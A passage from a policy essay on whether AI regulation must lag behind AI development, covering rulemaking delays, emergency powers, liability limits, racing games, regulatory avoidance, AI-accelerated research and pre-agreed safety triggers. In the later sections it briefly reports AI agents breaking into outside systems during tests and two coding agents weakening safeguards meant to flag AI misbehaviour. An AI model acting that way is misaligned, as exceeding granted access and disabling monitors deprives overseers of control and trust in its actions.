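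Regulators can also act on the growth itself, as governments did when they suppressed the virus. A measure strong enough to stop a risk from growing doesn't need constant adjustment, so delay can't make it unstable. But it has to start early, and it may be much more burdensome than a finely adjusted rule. The argument from delayed feedback is therefore strongest against attempts to let a fast-growing risk continue while keeping it close to a chosen level.

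For some dangers, even a stable system of correction is not safe enough. With a delay of five months and a doubling time of four months, the simplest model can be stable, but the risk still grows about 2.4-fold before the first correction takes effect. That may be tolerable for fraud or leaks of confidential data, where regulators can learn from early cases and prevent later ones, but not if the first case is an engineered pandemic. Feedback works only when people can survive a mistake and learn from it, so protection against such a danger has to be in place before the danger appears.

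## The argument that legitimate decisions take time

To protect people before a danger appears, a government has to impose rules on companies in advance. In a democracy, people expect such a rule to go through certain steps. Officials publish a draft and give reasons for it, the companies and citizens it affects can object, elected representatives vote on the rule or on the law behind it, and judges can strike it down. A company needs weeks to read a draft and work out what it would cost, and officials need more weeks to answer the objections. If a rule is legitimate only after it has gone through these steps, making one takes a minimum amount of time, however competent the officials are.

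Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* points out that democracy is partly meant to slow decisions down, through public deliberation, citizen participation, parliamentary oversight and judicial control. But the same essay calls a sluggish response to a pandemic practically a crime, so slowness is not good in itself.

The political theorist William Scheuerman argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that liberal thinkers divided government partly by tempo. Legislatures were supposed to deliberate slowly and make general rules for the future, courts to judge past acts, and executives to respond to events at once. As the economy and technology speed up, legislatures look inadequate and power shifts towards executives.

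An earlier article, Scheuerman's *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, applies the idea to constitutions, whose drafters want them to bind governments for a long and indefinite future. Scheuerman worries that rapid social change favours undemocratic ways of adapting them. The US Constitution is notoriously difficult to amend formally. When formal amendment is too slow, the constitution still changes, but the public has less say in how.

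Scheuerman's argument suggests that this part of the lag results from a tradeoff between speed and participation. A society can nearly always decide faster by letting fewer people take part, so whether the lag is structural depends on how much participation reformers can justifiably give up.

### The steps for an American AI rule

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced the steps for a licensing scheme under which developers would need government approval before releasing a model. Both organisations worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and Mark and Scher want the process to be much faster.

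Congress would have to act first. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license the most capable models. If Congress granted that authority, an agency would then draft a rule and take it through the steps below.

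| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| White House review of the draft | up to 90 |
| Public comment | 30–60, or 180 for a complex rule |
| Agency answers comments and writes the final text | no fixed limit |
| White House review of the final text | up to 90 |
| Separate approval to collect information from ten or more companies | up to 268 |

Mark and Scher give 208 days for the last step, but that total leaves out the final 60-day review on their own list.

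If the steps ran one after another, with 60 days for comment, they would take 508 days, plus the time the agency needed to write the final text. The listed comment periods make up about 120 of those days, or roughly a quarter. In the rest, officials review drafts, approve notices and prepare files. White House review has some democratic value because it lets an elected president check what agencies do, but it does not include public consultation.

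Most of these steps come from ordinary statutes and presidential orders, so Congress could remove them. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from public comment, White House review and the paperwork procedure. They accept that slow procedure may protect people from reckless rules, but they think reckless AI development is the greater danger.

Congress could not waive the Constitution, though. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for releasing models if it has procedural safeguards. A scheme to classify AI research as secret would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

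### How much of the delay is deliberation

American lawyers have argued for decades about whether delays in rule-making do any good. At a conference in 1990, Donald Elliott, then general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called such delay "ossification". The legal scholar Thomas McGarity developed the idea in a 1992 article, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He argued that since the mid-1970s, Congress, presidents and above all the courts had required more and more analysis in what had been a simple procedure. Because judges now took a "hard look" at each rule, he argued, agencies spent years assembling a record that could survive a lawsuit, or avoided making rules at all.

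Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested this in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, using 2,718 rules that the US Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990 after inviting public comment. They measured the time from the published proposal to the final rule.

| Finished within | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| One year | about 90% | about 65% |
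| Two years | more than 90% | about 90% |

Rule-making had clearly slowed, but it had not stopped. Fewer than one rule in a hundred took five years or more. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and the share of proposals that became rules fell only from 89% to 88%.

The extra time also allowed the National Park Service to answer the public more fully. Its average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. A typical 1959 rule dealt with the public's comments in one sentence, which said that all relevant matters had been considered. A 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park in Washington contained nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments. Yackee and Yackee suggest that the earlier rule-making may have been too fast. If so, some of the "ossification" is the deliberation that the legitimacy argument defends.

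Other research casts doubt on whether procedure causes most of the delay. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might speed rules up, though perhaps not those that had already taken a long time.

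In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), the law professor Richard Pierce replies that the Interior study left out the time spent on a rule before it was proposed. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules that took an average of four years before the agency published a proposal and only a year and a half afterwards. On that pattern, he estimates that most of the Interior rules really took six to eight years. This is probably too high, because he applies the ratio to rules that took two years after the proposal, and most of the Interior rules took less than one. The same ratio would give a total of under four years for a rule that took one year after the proposal, and about two years for one that took 200 days. The EPA's rules on toxic air pollution may also have needed much more preparation than a typical rule about parks.

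His other, stronger objection is that ossification affects only high-stakes rules. The whole federal government issues about a hundred of these a year, and he says the Interior figures mix them with thousands of routine ones. Yackee and Yackee's own data support him. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, but nearly all its other rules. The endangered species rules were often politically charged and could depend on complex scientific evidence. The agency and the basic procedure were the same, so the subject must have made much of the difference. A licensing rule for AI would have more in common with the endangered species rules than with the others.

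Pierce blames the courts for much of the time agencies spend before proposing a rule. Courts reject a final rule that the proposal did not adequately foreshadow, so an agency must nearly finish its rule before asking for public comments. Elliott compared the comment process to Japanese Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that really happens elsewhere. If he is right, cutting the comment period would lose less deliberation than it seems, because officials have already had the important conversations in private.

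Some delay has nothing to do with deliberation. *What Regulatory Ossification*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions a worker-safety rule that spent three years in White House review, where the limit is normally 90 days. Cato considers such cases exceptional. But a 1985 study that Pierce cites found that the EPA had met only 17% of the 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. Congress had set those deadlines, so elected representatives evidently thought legitimate rules could be ready sooner.

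Pierce's example of a faster regulator is the board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to give reasons for its decisions, but courts could not review those decisions. Within five years it had taken all the measures needed to cut explosions by 80%. The modern regulator of car safety, which did face court review, took almost twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. The two periods are very different, but the comparison suggests that giving reasons and holding a vote in Congress take much less time than preparing for lawsuits. Even so, five years is slow by the standards of AI.

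### Governing by emergency

Governments can act within days when they have to. Pierce notes that when the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve were trying to stop a financial collapse in September 2008, they found old statutes that let them act without mandatory procedures or court review.

| Date in 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 September | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
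| 16 September | The Federal Reserve agrees to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion in return for nearly 80% of the company |
| 19 September | The Treasury announces a guarantee for money market funds, where many people and firms keep cash |
| 20 September | The Treasury asks Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets |
| 29 September | The House of Representatives rejects the bill |
| 3 October | The House passes an amended bill, and President Bush signs it |

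The Federal Reserve was using a power that Congress had granted in 1932, and the Treasury was drawing on a fund from 1934. These emergency powers could be used quickly because legislators had debated them more than seventy years earlier. The new law took thirteen days, and even that short debate improved it. The Treasury's draft would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress allowed some review and added an inspector general and an oversight panel.

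The speed had drawbacks. Within six weeks of the vote, the Treasury had dropped its plan to buy mortgage assets and was buying shares in banks. That may have been the better policy, but Congress had mainly debated the original plan. Accountability also came late. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to take its stake in AIG, but awarded the shareholders nothing. Two years later, an appeals court threw out the case because the company that brought it had no right to sue over the deal.

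Emergency measures can also outlast the emergency, although the Treasury's guarantee ended after a year. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and gave sixteen of its surveillance provisions an expiry date, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Mark and Scher note that American agencies can skip public comment if they have "good cause", and that a court accepted this justification for a 2003 rule on pilots' certificates that responded to the same attacks.

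The exception is common. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey that found agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But if an agency skips a step, a court may later strike down the rule. In April 2022, a federal court struck down the requirement to wear masks on public transport, more than fourteen months after it began, partly because the health agency had not shown good cause for skipping public comment.

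Emergency powers would probably help less with AI than they did with the banks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Mark and Scher consider a poor basis for safety rules. Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. The government might be able to use it to give approved customers priority for computing power, but probably not to stop a company from publishing a model. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it in 2025, so its legal basis is still untested.

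Somebody also has to recognise the emergency. Britain's government already had the legal power to impose a lockdown in March 2020, so consultation and votes did not cause its ten-day delay.

### The law already in force

While legislators deliberate, AI developers are still bound by general laws on negligence, defective products, fraud and discrimination, which apply to a new technology from its first day. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that these laws are usually enough, and that legislators who try to keep up with each new technology tend to make things worse.

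One of his examples is the elevator. When elevators began to injure people, courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to those who built and ran them. Legislatures then added detailed rules. In 1901, Minnesota required elevator operators to have a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson thinks existing law can also deal with defamation by a chatbot, though the problem seems newer. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Under American law, defamation depends on whether someone was at fault in publishing a false and damaging statement, not on whether a person composed the words. A telephone company in Georgia was once liable for misprinting a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". An AI developer could likewise be liable if a badly designed model caused the falsehood, or if the developer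 knew about the falsehood and failed to correct it.

Dickinson's main warning is about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 against hackers who broke into sensitive systems. Ten years later, Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. On a broad reading, employees could then break the law by checking private email at work if their employer's policy forbade it. The Supreme Court didn't rule out that reading until 2021. So a law about a particular technology can go out of date too, and correcting it may take decades.

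He accepts that legislatures and agencies may be structurally unable to keep up with technology, and sees this as a reason for them to write fewer rules about it. Most people draw the opposite conclusion from the pacing problem.

Bennett Moses distinguishes four legal problems that new technology can cause, which offers a way to judge how much general law can handle. The table gives an example of each problem and suggests who could usually fix it.

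| Problem | Example | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology needs a law of its own | Safety tests for new AI models | A legislature |
| Nobody is sure how existing law applies | Whether a computer printout counts as evidence | Courts, case by case |
| Existing law covers too much or too little | An anti-hacking law that covers private email at work | Courts or a legislature |
| The reason for an old rule no longer holds | A rule that accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity | A legislature or an agency |

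Bennett Moses notes that the electric can opener caused none of these problems. She also criticises the image of a race between law and technology, because it treats each as a single thing with measurable progress. By her classification, there is a real legal vacuum only when a technology needs a law of its own. In the other cases, a law already exists, but it may be unclear or fit badly.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, rejects the idea of a "law lag" more completely. In *The Ethics of Invention* (2016), she criticises the belief that technology advances by its own momentum and society can only adapt. Law shapes technologies from the start. For example, copyright law affects which books and pictures a developer can safely use to train a model, and patent law affects which inventions attract investment. On this view, talk of a lag wrongly suggests that regulators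 arrive late to decisions they have been influencing all along. She is right that law is never absent. But developers may still release a dangerous model years before anyone has to test it, even if law influenced how they built it.

General law also lags. It applies from the first day, but a court may not rule for years. Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla, with its Autopilot system on, steered into a highway barrier. His family argued that the system was defective, and Tesla blamed Huang. They settled in April 2024, so no jury decided who was right. Fear of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but six years is a long time to wait for guidance on a technology that changes every few months.

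### Harms that liability handles badly

The threat of paying damages works well when the victim knows who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. Some of the most serious risks from AI don't meet these conditions.

A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It has a financial reason to spend only up to $10 million on prevention that would be worth $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but insurers could not pay $1 trillion either.

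With diffuse harms, each victim loses too little to sue. If misleading advice from a chatbot costs a million people $20 each, the total is $20 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $20. Consumer agencies and group lawsuits can deal with some of these cases, but they are less useful when people don't realise they have lost anything.

Other harms are hard to trace. Dickinson concedes that negligence law is harder to apply when the cause of an accident lies inside an opaque AI system. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the fault could lie in its code, its training data or an unexpected interaction between several parts.

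Courts can get around this by presuming carelessness when an accident of that sort rarely happens without it, or by holding a manufacturer liable without proof of fault. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a federal court in California let claims proceed although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software fault. The manufacturer was known in that case, but after a cyberattack, investigators might not know which model the attackers had used, let alone whether they could have succeeded without it.

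Society can therefore tolerate a longer lag for defamation, ordinary fraud and most accidents with machines, because courts can compensate victims under general law while legislators decide what to do. General law allows much less extra time for catastrophic harms and for harms that nobody can trace.

### How much of the minimum is fixed

Saward's *Slow Democracy* considers what part speed can play in the design of democratic institutions, and the American rulemaking procedure shows roughly how much designers could change. Suppose Congress had already created an AI agency with clear powers and exempted it from White House review and the paperwork procedure. The agency would still have to publish a draft rule, allow 30 to 60 days for comments, spend a month or two answering them and give companies about 30 days' notice. That adds up to three to five months. A risk that doubles every four months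 would grow 1.7 to 2.4 times in that period.

This is a rough estimate that leaves out the research behind the draft. It also assumes that courts review the rule while it is in force, so a lawsuit delays it only if a judge suspends it. But it is much shorter than the 508 days that the present steps take, which don't include the time to write the final text. An ordinary law could remove most of the difference, though presidents would lose some control over agencies and companies would lose chances to object. Reformers who are willing to hold the consultation after the rule is issued, as governments do in emergencies, could get below three months, but they would make more mistakes and lose more rules in court.

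Most of the time spent on a first law on a contested subject, such as the AI Act, goes on reaching agreement. Shorter comment periods or fewer reviews would not have settled the arguments over general-purpose models. Legislators can settle their differences quickly when they are frightened enough. In 2008, the US House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on a Monday, share prices crashed the same day, and by Friday the House had passed an amended version. A parliament debating AI before any disaster works without that pressure to agree, and its members can disagree for years about whether the danger is real.

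## The argument that competition keeps risk ahead of the rules

According to the argument from competition, people choose how fast a risk develops under pressure from rivals, whereas the doubling formula takes that speed as given. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground, and those that come under a rule look for ways around it. If so, faster rule-making may not close the gap, because the risk can speed up or move somewhere the rule doesn't reach.

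### A racing game

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10, and each can be cautious or race. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each developer that races also causes expected damage of 2 to itself and 2 to its rival, through accidents, lost trust or worse. In each cell, A's result comes first.

| | B is cautious | B races |
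|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both were cautious. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither developer is reckless or wrong about the danger.

Racing gains each developer only 1 here, which is 3 of extra market minus 2 of damage to itself. A fine or liability rule that cost each racer more than 1 would make caution the better choice for both, and so would a smaller prize. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that buyers could reward caution, because a hospital or bank can defend its decisions more easily if it can show who checked the model. The paper acknowledges that this works only if buyers insist on it. Fear could also end the race if each developer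 expected its own racing to do it more than 3 of damage. But developers disagree about the danger, and the least worried one would keep racing.

Repeated dealings also help discourage racing. If each developer responds to catching the other racing by racing permanently, a developer that cheats gains 1 at first and then loses 4 in every later round. This threat does not deter cheating if the cheating stays hidden for long, or if the first developer to reach a certain capability wins permanently, because then there are no later rounds.

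The game is different if one racer is enough to cause all the damage, 4 to each developer, and a second racer adds none.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| A races | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B, so mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable. A will be cautious only if it is at least 75% sure that B will be too. These developers need a way to check on each other more than they need fines.

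The two games also differ in what one country can achieve alone. If a government makes only A slow down, it removes half the damage in the first game and none in the second. Fraud and ordinary accidents are more like the first game, since the harm rises with the number of careless developers. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more like the second, because one release may be enough to cause the harm.

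AI developers have made it expensive for themselves to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments last for years, so slowing down would probably cut the company's income faster than its costs. Countries are under similar pressure. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh blame a "zero-sum game mindset" for reducing opportunities for cooperation.

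The outcome of the race affects how much lag a society can tolerate. If mutual caution lengthened a risk's doubling time from four months to eight, a society that could withstand an eightfold increase in that risk could tolerate a lag of two years instead of one, and the same institutions might then be fast enough.

### How companies adapt to rules

The economist Edward Kane studied the second half of the argument in banking, where he described a cycle he called the "regulatory dialectic". A rule makes some activity less profitable, banks find a way around it, the regulator rewrites the rule, and the banks adapt again. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), he argued that inflation had raised the reward for avoiding rules, while computers and telecommunications had made avoiding them cheaper.

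Ceilings on interest rates are the classic example. A 1933 US law led to limits on what banks could pay savers. In 1971, the first money market fund got around the limits by pooling savers' money to buy assets that paid market rates. When inflation pushed those rates far above the ceilings, money market funds grew from about $4 billion at the end of 1977 to more than $200 billion in late 1982. That October, Congress told regulators to let banks offer a competing account with no ceiling.

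This avoidance looked harmless because savers got better returns, but they had given up deposit insurance. In September 2008, a fund run by the company that had started the first fund of this kind could not repay its investors in full, and the Treasury responded with its guarantee.

A faster example comes from AI. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. By November, the chipmaker Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version that exchanged data at 400. The government took another eleven months to close this route, in October 2023.

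Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies the same idea to AI regulation as a whole. He describes AI governance as a *complex adaptive system*, in which companies, users and regulators keep adapting to one another. Under a law that sorts systems by risk, a company may split a high-risk system into parts, rename it, move the work to another country or pass the risk on to its customers. Compliance then rises while the harm reappears elsewhere. Paz doubts that finer risk categories would help, because companies would design around those too.

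Paz bases his argument on how complex systems behave in general, not on measurements of how much harm moves elsewhere. If a rule prevents 60% of some harm and a third of the prevented harm reappears elsewhere, the rule still cuts the total by 40%. Paz wants regulators to simulate companies' reactions before adopting a rule and to revise it afterwards, so he expects fixed rules to fail but doesn't think all governance must.

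### AI research that speeds itself up

Developers can now use AI to race faster. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The table gives the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

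| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by task. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that some of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, rather than from greater ability.

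A success rate is also different from a gain in speed. If all of the research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, agents that completed 46% of them would leave people with 54% of the work, and the research could go about 1.9 times as fast. At March's success rate, it could go 1.3 times as fast. The real gain may be smaller, because experiments also need scarce computing power and the hardest tasks hold up the rest. It may be larger if agents run experiments that people would not have had time for. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

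Some of the extra effort goes into safety. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's measure of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, partly because of new hires and staff moving from other work. But Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure", so testing is becoming more difficult as development speeds up. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors could increase the risk of humans losing control.

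### AI that helps the government

Governments could also use AI to draft rules, summarise objections, test models and search company records for violations. If AI speeds up regulators as much as it speeds up developers, the ratio of lag to doubling time need not rise.

The results so far are modest or narrow. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of working time. Consult, a tool the British government built to analyse public consultations, did much better at a single task. The government reported in 2025 that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Neither figure shows that a rule took effect sooner.

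Large-scale checking also looks feasible. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. But it was searching for break-ins that had already happened. AI checkers also need checking. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

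AI can't do much to speed up the steps that depend on people's consent. Legislators still have to agree, and witnesses and litigants still need time to prepare. A large company with good AI tools could study a draft rule in a day, which is an argument for shorter comment periods, but a small charity might still need weeks. Opponents of a rule can also use AI to write more objections for officials to answer.

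These steps limit the total gain. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, with 16 for research and drafting and eight for comments, hearings, votes and company preparation. The table shows how much a risk would grow while the government makes the rule.

| Time to make the rule | Risk doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: 24 months | 64 times | 4,096 times | 16.8 million times |
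| Drafting ten times faster: 9.6 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 776 times |
| Drafting takes no time: 8 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

With these invented numbers, AI-assisted drafting more than makes up for one halving of the doubling time, but not for two. Once drafting is almost instant, better AI saves the government no more time. Developers also have steps that are hard to shorten, such as training large models and building data centres. The outcome depends on which side runs out of work to automate first, and there is little evidence about that yet.

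Developers can also use a new model before they release it, and they can spend more than regulators. EconoTimes puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. An agency with 100 researchers would need about $60 million a year to match that. A legislature could provide the money and require developers to give regulators early access to their models.

### Time to build and time to check

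Rosenbacke and colleagues reject the idea that developers must build AI faster than anyone can check it. They call this "a choice", because checking takes time that the race does not allow. In the racing game, the two developers have that choice if they act together, but either one alone has much less of a choice because it can be cautious only by giving up part of the market.

Their remedy starts with publishing two numbers for each new generation of AI. The first is the time to build the system, from the start of training until it is ready for release. The second is the time to check it, measured as how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team set in advance. The review covers what the system can do, what people should not trust it with and what remains unexplained. The developer would also state in advance which checks it must finish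 before its next major step.

If checking a model takes longer than building one, unfinished reviews can pile up. Suppose a developer completes a model every six months and one team needs nine months to check each. The first review ends nine months after its model is ready. The fourth ends 18 months after its model is ready, and by then the developer has completed three newer models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". Paying for a second team would keep it from growing, so the problem is partly one of funding.

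A case at OpenAI shows that a company can be slow to recognise a risk even when no legislature is involved. Engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The delay was about two months even though OpenAI had full access to its own systems and needed no vote to investigate.

Publishing the numbers would not by itself make anyone safer. A long review can still miss the danger, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate both figures. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them an interest in the idea. They say that publication would reveal little about a developer's capabilities, but rivals would learn from a short build time how fast they have to go, which could backfire. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart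 Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first advanced AI, and found that the danger could rise as the teams learned more about one another's progress.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on expert opinion. It surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the later rounds, participants saw the others' anonymous answers and could revise their own. Participants rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, and 155 of them rated "governance failure".

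The survey defined governance failure as inadequate regulation and "oversight mechanisms that fail to keep pace with AI development", which leave society unable to manage the risks. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

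The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as usual. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14–17% for competitive dynamics and governance failure together, which suggests about 14% for governance failure. These figures are averages of opinion, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to take part.

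The survey can't settle whether governance has to lag, because its definition of the risk already included a failure to keep pace. Experts estimated how much harm would follow, not whether anyone could prevent the failure. In a second, more informative scenario, they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, and their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. They evidently thought the race could be influenced, although they had to imagine the measures for themselves. One expert suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it, but was less sure what would work between countries.

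### Agreement as the way out

Competition can therefore make a harmful lag structural for a developer or small country acting alone, but a group that can make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it has more options.

A promise made by one company alone does seem fragile. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2026 report in *Time* that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. We would expect this if the argument is right, but a company may also drop a pledge because the pledge was badly designed, and Amodei has said that Anthropic's safety policy had design faults.

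Rivals have sometimes bound one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before the United States had a central bank, banks in the New York clearing house examined their competitors and expelled those that failed. They suggest that binding limits on AI should take effect only when enough developers have signed, so that no developer has to stop first.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals had joined. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive.

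But the protocol came into force fifteen and a half months after countries first signed it, and the negotiations had already taken years. A risk that doubled every four months would grow nearly fifteenfold between signing and entry into force. An AI agreement that could in principle remove the lag may therefore come too late, unless the parties start to hold back before it binds them.

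## The case that faster cycles suffice

The Montreal Protocol took more than fifteen months to come into force, but when countries tightened it in 1990, the new limits took effect in about eight. Cases like this encourage people who think faster governance is enough. They argue that governance only has to respond before a risk does serious harm, not that legislators can rewrite rules as often as developers release models. The lag therefore only has to stay below L-safe, which may be a year or more for a risk that society can tolerate for a while.

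*Governing at Machine Speed* goes further with its principle of "temporal parity", which requires enforcement to work as fast as the AI does. It proposes software that would allow, change or block each action of an AI agent in less than a tenth of a second, though nobody has tested the design in use. The software would still apply rules that people had written months earlier. This helps the case for faster cycles, because enforcement can be instant even when rule-making is slow, provided that people have decided beforehand what should happen.

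### Pre-agreed triggers

Stock exchanges have used the best-known pre-agreed triggers since 1988, the year after American share prices fell by more than 20% in a day. Under the current rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. A computer checks the index every second, so nobody has to decide whether a fall is serious enough to stop trading.

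In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% trigger stopped trading on four days, including 16 March, when it did so one second after the market opened. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, although the futures exchange CME had to stop trading by hand and took about a minute. It concluded that the mechanism "worked as intended" and calmed the market without causing harm.

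Exchanges and trading firms wrote that report, so they were partly judging their own rules, but other research reached similar conclusions. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but the halts brought buyers back to the worst-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market. According to *Circuit breakers and market quality*, traders held back just before the halts instead of rushing to sell. Despite the halts, share prices kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many bonds as it took to steady the markets.

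China's version failed within a week. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the main share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after it began. The regulator then suspended the mechanism, saying it had done more harm than good. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts thought the triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, anyone who feared a second had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. A threshold for AI could similarly lead developers to rush to finish a model before a halt.

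The American triggers have needed revision too. Regulators first set them in points on the Dow Jones index, and in 1988 the lower limit of 250 points was a fall of about 12%. Regulators had raised that limit to 350 points by October 1997, when the market first hit it, but the index had grown so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. They switched to percentages the next year and lowered them in 2012, after a sudden crash in May 2010 had failed to set off the triggers. A trigger saves time on each decision but still needs occasional revision, as the EU's compute threshold does.

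### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI developers have set triggers for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. In these policies, the companies name dangerous capabilities, mainly in biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control, and state what they will do if a model reaches one.

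Companies have acted on the thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give novices significant help with biological or similar weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

A more expensive case came in August 2026. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework and calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. By 18 August, OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, according to *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). Its largest planned reinforcement learning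 run stayed on hold, while smaller runs continued.

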